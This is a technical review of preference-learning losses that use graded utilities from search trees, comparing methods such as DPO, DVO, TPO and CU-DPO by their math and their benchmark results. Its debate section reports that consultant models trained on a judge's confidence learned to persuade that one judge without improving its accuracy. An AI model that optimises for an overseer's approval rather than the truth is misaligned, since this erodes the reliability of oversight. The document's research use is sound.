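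With TGPO's formula, the weights for the example are 2.4 for A over C, 1.5 for B over C and 0.9 for A over B. Dividing all three utilities by ten would leave these weights unchanged, because the standard deviation would also shrink tenfold. In a state with only two actions, the standard deviation is half the gap between their utilities, so the weight is always 2 (or 1.4 with the sample formula for the standard deviation). Chen, Zhao and colleagues say the weighting focuses training on decisions with the most at stake, but dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the difference between important and unimportant states. The formula mainly ranks pairs within a state that has three or more actions.

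TGPO nevertheless beat DPO on both web benchmarks. The DPO baseline also used step labels from the tree, and both methods started from a fine-tuned model:

| Training | Online-Mind2Web success | Redundant steps | C-WebShop success | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8% | 2.76 | 70.3% | 1.26 |
| Then DPO | 34.0% | 2.88 | 72.1% | 1.41 |
| Then TGPO instead | 38.4% | 2.52 | 78.6% | 0.97 |

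TGPO's gains over DPO amount to about 13 tasks out of 300 on Online-Mind2Web and three out of 50 on C-WebShop, where KTO with tree labels came within half a task of TGPO. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the weights contributed, especially if many states had only two actions.

### Regression on values

Instead of adjusting a comparison, a loss can set a numerical target for each step. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, take the advantage formula from the token-level theory, apply it to whole steps and penalise the squared error:

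$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DVO}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \big[\,r + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\,\big]\right)^2.$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ and $\hat V(s')$ are the estimated values of the states before and after the step. DVO needs no pairs, because the change in value sets a separate target for each step.

If $r + \hat V(s')$ is each sibling's utility, the targets for A and C differ by 0.8, so their log-ratios differ by 1.6, as in the ideal policy. The parent's value cancels between siblings, but it does affect how probable they become overall:

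| Estimate of the parent's value | Target probabilities of A, B and C | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41, the average under the reference policy | 0.53, 0.44, 0.27 | 1.24 |
| 0.52, the exact value under the ideal policy | 0.43, 0.35, 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.76, a visit-weighted average with 8, 3 and 1 visits | 0.27, 0.22, 0.13 | 0.62 |

No policy can satisfy the first row, because its probabilities add up to more than 1. The third row leaves 38% of the probability for steps that the search never sampled. DVO estimates the parent's value from a visit-weighted average, so how the search allocates visits affects training here too. Pairwise losses avoid this error, but they give no direct information about how probable the good steps should be overall.

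Zhang, Cui and colleagues trained for three rounds, with 10,000 problems in each. They ran up to 80 search iterations per problem and chose four positive and four negative examples from each tree. Step-DPO, which applies DPO to step pairs, used the same trees in the first round.

| Model | GSM8K: start | Step-DPO | DVO | MATH: start | Step-DPO | DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 81.4 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 47.6 |
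| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.4 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 40.3 |

DVO leads by about 2 to 4 points throughout. These models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the consistent lead is good evidence for regression on values. It is less clear evidence for graded labels alone, because DVO also drops the comparison between siblings. DVO's lead over Step-DPO was smaller on four commonsense reasoning tests, and Step-DPO scored slightly higher on ARC-C (82.0 against 81.7).

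The method depends on accurate values. Accuracy fell noticeably when the search ran for too few iterations, and running more than 40 generally gave better results. A version that treated the whole solution as one action did worse than stepwise DVO but still beat DPO.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, combine regression with DPO. Their method, SVPO, adds a small value head to the language model, which predicts a value between −1 and 1 for each state. With $\Delta V$ for the difference between the predicted values of the two branches, the loss is

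$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SVPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h) + \max(0,\; g - \Delta V) + (\beta h - \Delta V)^2.$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The second trains the value head to separate the two branches by at least $g$, and the third pulls the implicit reward gap towards the value gap. Chen, Liao and colleagues block the third term's gradient from reaching the value head, so that term changes only the policy's preferences.

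The squared term makes the optimum finite. If the value head reproduces the utilities, the optimal shift under this loss is 1.9 for A over C, where the ideal is 1.6, and 1.0 for A over B, where the ideal is 0.6. The DPO term causes the overshoot, which shrinks as the value gap widens.

On DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, SVPO scored 59.5 on MATH, compared with 58.3 without the squared term, 57.1 for DPO on whole solutions and 56.9 for supervised fine-tuning. On OCWCourses, a harder set outside the training distribution, the scores were 34.2, 32.1, 28.3 and 27.5. The squared term accounts for half of the gain over DPO on MATH and just over a third on OCWCourses.

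The results for the value head are clearer evidence that grades matter. Chen, Liao and colleagues train it to predict $Q$ values with a squared error and a pairwise term, then use it to guide a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the best ones. With three partial solutions, accuracy on MATH was 67.2. Removing the pairwise term lowered it to 63.7, and removing the squared error lowered it to 56.7. Without the squared error, keeping three partial solutions was less accurate than keeping one. Comparisons between siblings had taught the value head to order steps from the same parent, but not to compare steps from different parents.

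### Ranked lists and graphs

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, train on a ranked list of complete solutions instead of one pair. With $r_i$ for a solution's implicit reward, $v_i$ for its score and $k_i$ for its current rank by implicit reward, their loss is

$$-\sum_{v_i > v_j}\lambda_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j), \qquad \lambda_{ij}=\left\lvert 2^{v_i}-2^{v_j}\right\rvert\left\lvert\frac{1}{\log(1+k_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+k_j)}\right\rvert.$$

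The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ comes from learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. It is larger for pairs of solutions with very different scores and for pairs that include the top of the list. If A, B and C were complete solutions already in the right order, the weights would be 0.57 for A over C, 0.19 for A over B and 0.08 for B over C. B over C has a wider utility gap than A over B but gets less than half the weight. Favoring the top of the list suits a search engine, whose users mostly look at the first results, but it suits the example less well because the reference policy takes C half the time and avoiding C is the most important thing to learn.

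All the weights are positive, so a policy can keep lowering the loss by spreading the implicit rewards further apart, and the optimal gap between them is infinite, as with TGPO.

TPO also has an *adaptive step reward*, which compares two solutions step by step and multiplies each step's contribution to the margin by 1 plus the similarity in meaning between the paired steps. Shared steps still cancel, but paraphrased steps get almost twice the normal weight. Liao and colleagues intend this to offset the small margins between overlapping solutions, but it could also train the model more strongly against a harmless paraphrase.

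TPO's training data contained ten solutions for each of about 10,800 problems, many of them branching from steps of a correct solution, and ChatGPT scored each solution from −100 to 100. TPO raised Qwen2-7B's average over four mathematics benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.4, while DPO raised it to 50.9. For DeepSeekMath 7B, TPO raised the average from 69.5 to 73.4, and DPO raised it to 71.9. Removing the ranked list from TPO lowered the average by 2.4 points on Qwen and 1.2 on DeepSeekMath, while removing the adaptive step reward lowered it by 0.4 and 0.3.

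Training on the list helps, but the grades may not be the reason. TPO trains on all ten solutions, while DPO uses only a pair, and TPO's scores rose steadily as the list grew, so the gain could come from the extra data. Training on the same ten solutions with equal weights would separate the two effects. Both methods also hurt performance outside mathematics. Qwen2-7B's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell from 75.0 to 68.3 after DPO and to 65.9 after TPO.

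Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, replace the list with a graph. Their method, GraphDPO, sorts the answers to a prompt into layers by score and compares each answer with everything in the layers below it. If $s_i$ is an answer's implicit reward, the loss for that answer is

$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j\ \text{worse than}\ i} e^{s_j}\Big).$$

This is the negative log-probability that answer $i$ ranks ahead of every worse answer under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. GraphDPO averages the loss over every answer that has a worse one. In the example, it compares A with both B and C, and B with C. Processing layers from the bottom up requires only one running total, so computation grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than the number of pairs, which can reach 45 for ten answers.

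GraphDPO uses scores only to assign layers. If B's utility rose from 0.6 to 0.89, the loss would not change. Liu and colleagues suggest that graph connections could carry fractional weights, but they have not tested this. The graph term alone has its optimum at infinity, so the full objective also penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

When a verified solution is available, GraphDPO places it above the worse answers and gives it extra weight early in training, when the model produces few correct answers of its own. Liu and colleagues report that on GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark APPS, GraphDPO beat DPO, list-based losses and other methods that train on several samples per problem.

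### Ties

Ties are common in search trees, especially when each branch has only one rollout. Human and model judges also produce them. Guo and colleagues found a pair in a popular preference dataset where both answers correctly describe the career of the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois and score 8.5, yet the dataset marks one as preferred.

Plain DPO treats a preference label on a tied pair as certain and pushes the two answers apart without limit. A margin based on the score gap does not help, because a gap of zero reduces the loss to plain DPO. TGPO gives tied pairs zero weight, TPO includes only pairs with different scores, and GraphDPO puts tied answers in the same layer, so tied pairs contribute nothing to the loss in any of the three methods.

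A soft target of 0.5 instead gives a loss that is lowest at $h = 0$, so it holds the ratio of the two branches' probabilities at its reference value. DVO does the same by giving both steps the same target. This is useful if sibling D repeats A in different words, since training should not favour one wording over the other. But if two branches tie only because each had a single rollout, dropping the pair is safer, because this loss works against a real difference that more rollouts would reveal.

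Two methods make a tie a third possible outcome. DPO-RK, which Chen, Yang and colleagues developed from a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, uses a threshold $k$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\beta h-k), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2k}-1)\,\sigma(\beta h-k)\,\sigma(-\beta h-k).$$

Training raises the probability of the outcome recorded in the data. The loss for a tie is lowest when the shift is zero, while the loss for a win still keeps falling as the shift grows, and the threshold is the same offset for every pair. TODO, from Guo and colleagues, uses an algebraically identical loss with a lower threshold. Two equal branches tie half the time under DPO-RK's $k = \log 3$ and about a quarter of the time under TODO's 0.5. Chen, Yang and colleagues also test DPO-D, which uses a different formula for ties.

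In their translation and summarisation experiments, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered quality but kept the policy closer to the reference. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same mix of clear and tied pairs, roughly matched the quality of DPO trained only on clear pairs and diverged less from the reference. They also recognised ties better. On new translation pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear preferences but only 33% of the ties, while DPO-RK identified 75% of the clear preferences and 72% of the ties. The standard deviation of the margins on tied pairs was 1.3 for DPO-RK and 13.2 for DPO.

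Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs, 0–30% of which were ties. TODO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, even on data without ties. Neither study used search trees, where a tie can mean either that two steps are equally good or that there has not yet been enough search to distinguish them.

### The losses side by side

The last column gives the best shift for A over C when $\beta$ is 0.5 and the labels in the loss don't conflict. The ideal policy has a shift of 1.6.

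| Method | Loss | Use of the grade | Best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Order only | Infinite |
| IPO | $(h - 1/(2\tau))^2$ | Order only | $1/(2\tau)$, whatever the gap |
| Soft targets | Cross-entropy with label $\sigma(\gamma\,\Delta u)$ | Sets the label | 1.6 if $\gamma = 1$ |
| MCTS-DPO | Cross-entropy with label $N_w/(N_w+N_l)$ | $Q$ sets the order, visits set the label | 4.2 with 8 and 1 visits |
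| Offset DPO, SPPD | $-\log\sigma(\beta h-\delta)$ | Sets the offset | Infinite |
| TGPO | $-w\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Sets the weight, except between only two actions | Infinite |
| DVO | Squared error on each step's log-ratio | Sets the target | 1.6 |
| SVPO | DPO plus squared error on the value gap | Trains a value head, which sets the target | 1.9 |
| TPO | Weighted DPO over all pairs in a list | Sets the order and the weights | Infinite |
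| GraphDPO | Each answer against all worse ones | Sets the layers | Infinite without the added penalty |
| DPO-RK, TODO | Separate terms for wins and ties | Decides whether a pair is a tie | Infinite for a win, 0 for a tie |

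## What graded labels change in the trained model

An experiment can isolate the effect of the grades by training on the same pairs twice, once with the grades and once with only the order. Few experiments do this. Most graded methods also change which pairs enter training, how many there are, or what else the model learns from. SPPD did compare graded margins with fixed ones, and the grades added between 0.3 and 2 points. A 2024 debate experiment ran a similar test on soft targets and found a clearer effect.

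### Debaters graded by a judge's confidence

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about short stories. Two copies of the model read a story and a question about it. One defends the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each writes an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech after reading both openings. A judge model picks the winner and gives its confidence, but sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote. Debate is a proposed way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models, since each debater has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

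The training pairs come from a small search tree, which Arnesen and colleagues call branching rollouts:

1. One debater is the target. It writes two alternative openings, and its opponent writes one.
2. Each opening starts a separate version of the debate. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent writes one.
3. The judge reads the four finished debates and gives its confidence in the target's side in each.
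4. A second speech gets the confidence from the one debate it appears in. An opening gets the average of the two debates that follow from it.

Each tree gives three sibling pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches. Both speeches in a pair respond to the same prompt and face the same opposing speech. A round of collection uses each side of 1,252 questions as the target once, which produces 7,512 pairs. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds, sampling the second from the model trained on the first.

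The loss uses soft targets, with $\gamma = 7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, plus a small supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred speech. Suppose the debates after one opening end with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and those after the other end with 0.5 and 0.3. The openings score 0.7 and 0.4, so the label is $\sigma(7 \times 0.3)$, or 0.89, and the best shift is 4.2. If the scores differed by only 0.05, the label would be 0.59 and the best shift 0.7.

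Because the size of the gap sets the label, the judge's confidence has to be well calibrated. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when asked for a percentage, so Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts and took its confidence from the probability it gave to each debater's name.

### A test that changes only the labels

Before the main experiment, Arnesen and colleagues trained one round with each of four kinds of label. Three were soft targets based on the judge's confidence $C$, on $\log C$, or on the logit, $\log(C/(1-C))$. They chose $\gamma$ separately for each so that the preferred speeches received the same total weight. The fourth came from ordinary DPO, which always labels the speech with the higher confidence as the winner.

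| Utility | Wins against the model before DPO | Wins against ordinary DPO | Wins against raw confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the confidence | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Log of the confidence | 79% | 67% | 41% |

Both versions did clearly better than ordinary DPO and slightly worse than raw confidence. This is good evidence that keeping the grades helps, and the effect is much larger than in the SPPD comparison.

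The test does not show how much of the benefit comes from the grades themselves. Soft targets also give every pair a finite optimum, which could help even if the labels contained no information about how much better the preferred response is. A control that gave every pair the same soft label, such as 0.8, would separate the two explanations. The judge that supplied the labels also decided the win rates, so the test measures how well each model learned to produce responses that judge prefers.

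The three versions disagree about which differences matter:

| Confidences of the two speeches | Raw gap | Gap in log | Gap in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The log version gives the most weight to differences between bad speeches and hopeless ones, and the logit version emphasizes differences at both extremes. Raw confidence gives equal improvements equal weight, which makes sense if the aim is to raise average confidence. The same choice arises whenever a tree's utilities are success rates. Raw confidence is only a reasonable default, because the evidence for it is a narrow win on a single task.

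With $\gamma = 1$, the logit version has a useful interpretation. Its label is the probability that the first speech wins and the second loses, given that exactly one of them wins. If siblings A and B have success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and get one rollout each, they often tie. When they don't, A wins 86% of the time, which is exactly the logit label:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = 0.86.$$

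Binary labels from single rollouts, with ties dropped, therefore average to a graded label. If training included many such labels for the same pair, ordinary DPO would have a finite optimum, at a shift of 3.6 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Averaging many rollouts and then recording only the winner discards this gradation. A designer who runs more rollouts should keep the resulting score, because otherwise the extra precision will make the labels more extreme than the evidence justifies.

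### Better debaters and more accurate judges

The final model used raw confidence and both rounds of data. It won 82.5% of its debates against the pre-DPO model. On 433 held-out questions, the judge also identified the correct answer 4 percentage points more often when the final model argued both sides than when the pre-DPO model did. The training did not aim to improve the judge's accuracy or use correct answers as a reward.

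This rise is evidence that training on debates helps, but not that graded labels in particular do, because the baseline model had no preference training.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained *consultants*, which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent, using the same loss with $\gamma = 10$. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards, but the judge became no better at identifying the correct answer. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the model it started from, while the final consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this difference was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

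The debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuades one particular judge. Graded labels trained both debaters and consultants to raise the judge's confidence, but whether this also helped the judge find the truth depended on whether they had an opponent.

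### Eight strategies from one root

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) applies graded utilities to mathematics. Its method, CU-DPO, samples eight solutions to each problem, prompting for a different strategy each time, such as working backwards, algebraic manipulation or checking every result. In a search tree, these solutions would form eight branches from the root, with no further branching.

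A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judges every solution on correctness, efficiency and coherence, with scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ between 0 and 1. It also chooses the weights for each problem, and the utility is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3).$$

The judge gives correctness the most weight. The other two scores distinguish between solutions that are all correct or all wrong, which a check of the final answer cannot do. Across the 3,600 solutions, the correlation between utility and measured quality was 0.85.

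Training then has two phases. The first pairs the best of the eight solutions with each of the other seven, which gives 3,150 pairs from 450 problems. It is meant to teach the model which strategy suits a problem. The second is meant to teach it to carry out a strategy well. The original model rewrites solutions that scored below 0.4, without seeing the correct answer, and the method keeps only the rewrites that score higher. After rewriting, 88% of the 1,247 weak solutions reached a utility of at least 0.6. Mohsin and colleagues then formed 2,680 pairs from the original and rewritten solutions.

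After training, the models chose the strategy that the judge ranked best 68–78% of the time, up from 35–46%. Scores on the problems themselves rose by up to 6.6 points. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| DPO with binary labels | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
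| CU-DPO, first phase only | 66.1 | 43.7 | 37.8 |
| CU-DPO, both phases | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

Each test set has 150 problems, so the largest gain is about ten more problems solved. But CU-DPO beat binary DPO on all three sets for all seven models, and scores varied by only about half a point between training runs. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, this model scored 79.2% after CU-DPO and 76.1% after binary DPO.

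The models became much better at choosing strategies, but this did little for their accuracy. The first phase alone raised average accuracy by less than a point for every model and lowered several individual scores. Most of the accuracy improvement came with the second phase, which added rewritten solutions. The target strategy was also the one rated highest by the same judge that labelled the training data.

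CU-DPO also differs from the binary baseline in more than its labels. Mohsin and colleagues explain that binary DPO cannot form useful comparisons between two correct solutions or two wrong ones, which implies that the baseline trained on different pairs. The rewritten solutions and the order of the phases could also explain part of the lead, so the gains support the whole procedure without isolating what the grades contributed.

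The two phases are also less separate than intended. Of the 2,680 pairs in the second phase, 1,989 compare two original solutions. Each strategy has only one original solution per problem, so at least 74% of the phase's pairs compare different strategies. The second phase therefore kept training the choice of strategy, although it was meant to improve execution.

Adding Step-DPO afterwards raised all three scores by about 2 more points. This is consistent with the model learning different things from forks at the root and at later steps, although a third stage of training might have helped anyway.

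### Does DPO recover the utilities?

Mohsin and colleagues claim to prove that, at the minimum of the DPO loss, the difference between two implicit rewards equals the difference between the utilities. This is true for some labels but not for the ones CU-DPO uses. If the claim were true as stated, ordinary DPO would reach the ideal policy without soft targets.

It holds for soft targets with $\gamma = 1$, and for binary labels drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Random labels are less efficient, however. For two solutions with utilities of 0.9 and 0.6, estimating the gap of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 draws.

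In CU-DPO, however, the solution with the higher utility is always labeled as preferred, so the loss has no minimum at any finite difference $\Delta r$ between the implicit rewards. The proof in the appendix correctly derives the slope of the loss as $\sigma(\Delta r) - 1$, which is negative for every finite $\Delta r$. This contradicts the proof's next step, which assumes a minimum where the model's preference probabilities match the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

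The choice of pairs makes the problem worse. The first phase compares the best solution with each of the others, so its binary labels don't rank the others against each other. If A, B and C were the solutions, the pairs A over B and A over C would lower B and C in the same way, although B is much better than C. With soft targets, the same two pairs would also determine the gap between B and C, because A's lead would be 0.3 over B and 0.8 over C.

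Mohsin and colleagues support the claim with a plot in which implicit reward rises almost linearly with utility ($R^2 = 0.97$). This suggests that the model learned to recognise degrees of quality from many problems. But the claim requires a slope of 1, and $R^2$ could be just as high with a slope of 5.

Mohsin and colleagues describe the training as utility-weighted, but the loss they print in the main text and the appendix is ordinary DPO, so it is unclear whether the experiments used that loss. In one test they trained CU-DPO and binary DPO on growing shares of the second-phase data and measured how often each model won held-out comparisons. Binary DPO was ahead by about a point with a quarter of the data, and CU-DPO was ahead by more than 2 points with all of it. They attribute CU-DPO's deficit on the smaller share to the stronger gradients of binary labels. That explanation fits soft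 targets, which give smaller gradients, but it doesn't fit the loss they print.

### The claimed saving in samples

A second theorem says that graded utilities need fewer samples than binary comparisons by a factor of about $K \log K$ for $K$ solutions per problem, which is 24 for eight solutions. The argument counts how many labels it takes to learn the full ranking:

- With utilities, eight scores are enough, because sorting them gives the ranking.
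- With comparisons, the proof draws pairs at random until each of the 28 possible pairs has appeared at least once. For eight solutions this takes about 110 draws on average.

The large number comes mostly from drawing pairs at random, which repeats some pairs. A sorting algorithm that chooses its comparisons needs at most 16. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing comparisons well removes most of the difference, but say that annotators usually label comparisons in batches, so the choices within a batch can't depend on earlier answers in it. Even then, a batch could include each of the 28 pairs exactly once.

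The theorem also doesn't describe Mohsin and colleagues' experiment. The judge scores all eight solutions before any pairs exist, and a program can compute all 28 binary labels from those scores, so graded and binary training would start from the same eight judgements. Mohsin and colleagues point out that they used 5,830 pairs instead of all 12,600, but this reduction comes from selecting pairs, which a binary method could also do.

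Graded labels do carry more information, as the 400 random draws for a single gap illustrate. Training benefits from it only if the loss uses the size of the gap and the scores are accurate enough for that size to be meaningful. When Mohsin and colleagues had the judge score the same solutions five times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.087. With independent errors of that size, the judge would rank two solutions in the wrong order about one time in five when their true utilities differ by 0.1. In the second phase, 43% of the pairs had a measured gap below 0.15.

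### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

Many methods, including AlphaLLM-CPL and SPPD, avoid such errors by discarding pairs with narrow gaps. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested this practice on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers rated by a language model. They divided the pairs into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Wider gaps led to better models, faster convergence, and larger margins between preferred and rejected answers.

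This supports filtering when the loss is DPO. But Pang and colleagues found that pairs with narrow gaps were useful with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs in order from wide to narrow gaps. For the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5, it instead trains the model only to reproduce the preferred answer. This worked better than leaving those pairs out.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted |
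|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, imitation below a gap of 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, imitation below a gap of 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, imitation below a gap of 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4.1. Results on other benchmarks were weaker. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, MixDPO scored 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for DPO.

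The last two rows matter for choosing a cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 replaces comparison with imitation for about half of the data, and the adjusted win rate falls almost to its starting value. The model apparently learns something from comparing answers with moderate gaps that it cannot learn from the preferred answers alone. Imitating all the preferred answers, without any DPO, left the model worse than before.

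In a search tree, a narrow gap between two steps' scores can mean that both are good, both are bad, or the scores are too imprecise to separate them. Imitating the preferred step makes sense only if both are good. UltraFeedback also pairs answers that differ from the first word onward, so results on it may not apply to siblings that share a long prefix.

Soft targets are another way to keep narrow pairs. With $\gamma = 7$, the first update on a pair with a gap of 0.05 is about a sixth of its size under ordinary DPO, while a pair with a gap of 0.8 gets almost the full update. If narrow pairs do harm mainly because DPO treats their labels as certain, soft targets should remove much of the harm without a cut-off. Pang and colleagues did not test this.

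The spread of utilities within a problem seems to matter too. Mohsin and colleagues grouped their 450 problems by the difference between the best and worst of the eight utilities. CU-DPO raised accuracy by 10.4 points on problems where this difference exceeded 0.35, and by 6.2 points on the others. These were the training problems, so part of both gains may be memorisation.

### What the model still gets wrong

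A utility gap describes the data and stays the same throughout training. How much a pair can still teach also depends on what the model has already learned. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, choose pairs by the model's current margin. Let $p = \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is that margin, so that $p$ is near 1 when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly. The loss then has a slope of size $1-p$ and a curvature of $p(1-p)$, which measures how quickly the slope changes. Their score for a pair is

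$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon},$$

with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero.

| Model's current ranking | p | Slope | Curvature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Confidently right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

SAGE divides the data into pools, scores the pairs in each pool with the current model and trains only on the highest-scoring ones. These are pairs that the model confidently ranks wrongly, where the correction is large and the loss surface is fairly flat. Early pools contain more pairs that a judge model considers easy, and later pools contain more hard ones. Like AlphaLLM-CPL, SAGE moves from easy pairs to hard ones, but within each pool it has the opposite preference and favours pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

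Wu and colleagues trained on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Their loss was noise-contrastive alignment, which pushes each answer's implicit reward up or down separately instead of comparing two answers. The table gives average scores over eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | All pairs | Random subset of the same size as SAGE's | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
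| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |

SAGE beat training on all the pairs with every model, while random subsets did worse. Over five runs with the smallest model, SAGE averaged 37.3 and all pairs averaged 36.1. The advantage is modest but probably real. The ranking of pairs also changed a lot during training, with a correlation below 0.5 between early and late checkpoints, so a selection made once at the start would soon be out of date.

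The curvature explanation is less convincing. For a single margin, the score and the ordinary loss both fall as $p$ rises, so they rank pairs in the same order, and dividing by the curvature doesn't change the ranking. It can make a difference in SAGE only because the method adds up separate scores for the two answers and divides by their length. The full method did beat selection by current loss, by 1.1 points on the smallest model. At the start of training, if the policy equals the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero and SAGE ranks the shortest pairs highest.

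The utility gap comes from the search and the current margin from the model being trained, and none of these experiments combines them. If the model in the three-sibling example came to favour C over A, the pair A over C would have both a wide utility gap and a confident mistake, making it the obvious pair to train on. But wrong labels are also concentrated among apparent confident mistakes, because a good model will favour the rejected option when the label is wrong. Wu and colleagues could largely ignore this risk because they checked the final answer of every solution. When siblings are scored by only a few rollouts, a selection rule like theirs also needs to require a wide utility gap, or it will tend to select pairs that the search mislabelled.

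## Sibling pairs compared with other training data

A tree search takes more compute than sampling answers independently, so sibling pairs are worth collecting only if they train a better model. Few experiments directly test whether they do.

### Siblings against independent answers

The most careful test comes from *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington. They used a language model to write about 48,000 prompts, each with four to six constraints that a program can check. One prompt asks for a graduation speech with every vowel capitalised, seven words in bold and exactly three exclamation marks. An answer's score is the share of constraints it meets.

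For the independent pairs, Kim and colleagues sampled 64 separate answers to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For the sibling pairs, they used the same model to run a Monte Carlo tree search up to five levels deep, with four continuations at each node and four rollouts from each continuation. They then paired complete rollouts from two siblings, so these are branch pairs. The model's self-evaluation helped guide the search, but the labels depended only on the program's scores.

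Each comparison held fixed the number of pairs, the number of distinct prompts, and how many constraints the preferred and rejected answers met. After one pass of DPO, the models were evaluated on IFEval, a standard benchmark with at most three constraints per prompt, and on three harder sets with four, five and six constraints per prompt, respectively. The test constraints differed from the training ones, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every constraint in its prompt.

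Across 24 kinds of training set and four tests, sibling pairs did better in 82 of 96 comparisons. Their average lead was 0.5 points on IFEval, 1.6 on the four-constraint test and 1.0 on each of the other two. DPO made a much bigger difference than the choice of pairs. In one typical setting, it raised the four-constraint score from 27.8 to 36.7 with independent pairs and to 39.3 with sibling pairs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the advantage of sibling pairs does not justify the complexity of tree search in ordinary cases.

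Sibling pairs had a larger lead when the two answers in a pair were close in quality. For training prompts with four or five constraints, their average lead on the four-constraint test was 3.2 points when the answers differed by one constraint, and 0.9 points when they differed by two or three. This fits the argument for sibling pairs, because a shared beginning removes unrelated differences between the answers, and those differences matter less when the gap in quality is large.

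The shared beginning may not explain all of the sibling pairs' advantage, because guided search also produces different answers than plain sampling does. Using pairs of answers from the same trees that split at the root, and so share no text, would separate the two effects. Sampling more independent answers is unlikely to close the gap, since the benefit levelled off at around 32 answers per prompt.

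### Contrast and difficulty

Kim and colleagues also varied how many constraints separated the two answers. These are the scores on the four-constraint test after training on sibling pairs from five-constraint prompts:

| Difference in constraints met | Preferred answer meets four | Preferred answer meets all five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 32.4 | 32.1 |

The difference between the preferred and rejected answers mattered far more than whether the preferred answer was perfect. A parent node in a search tree can therefore yield a useful pair even if none of its branches fully succeeds.

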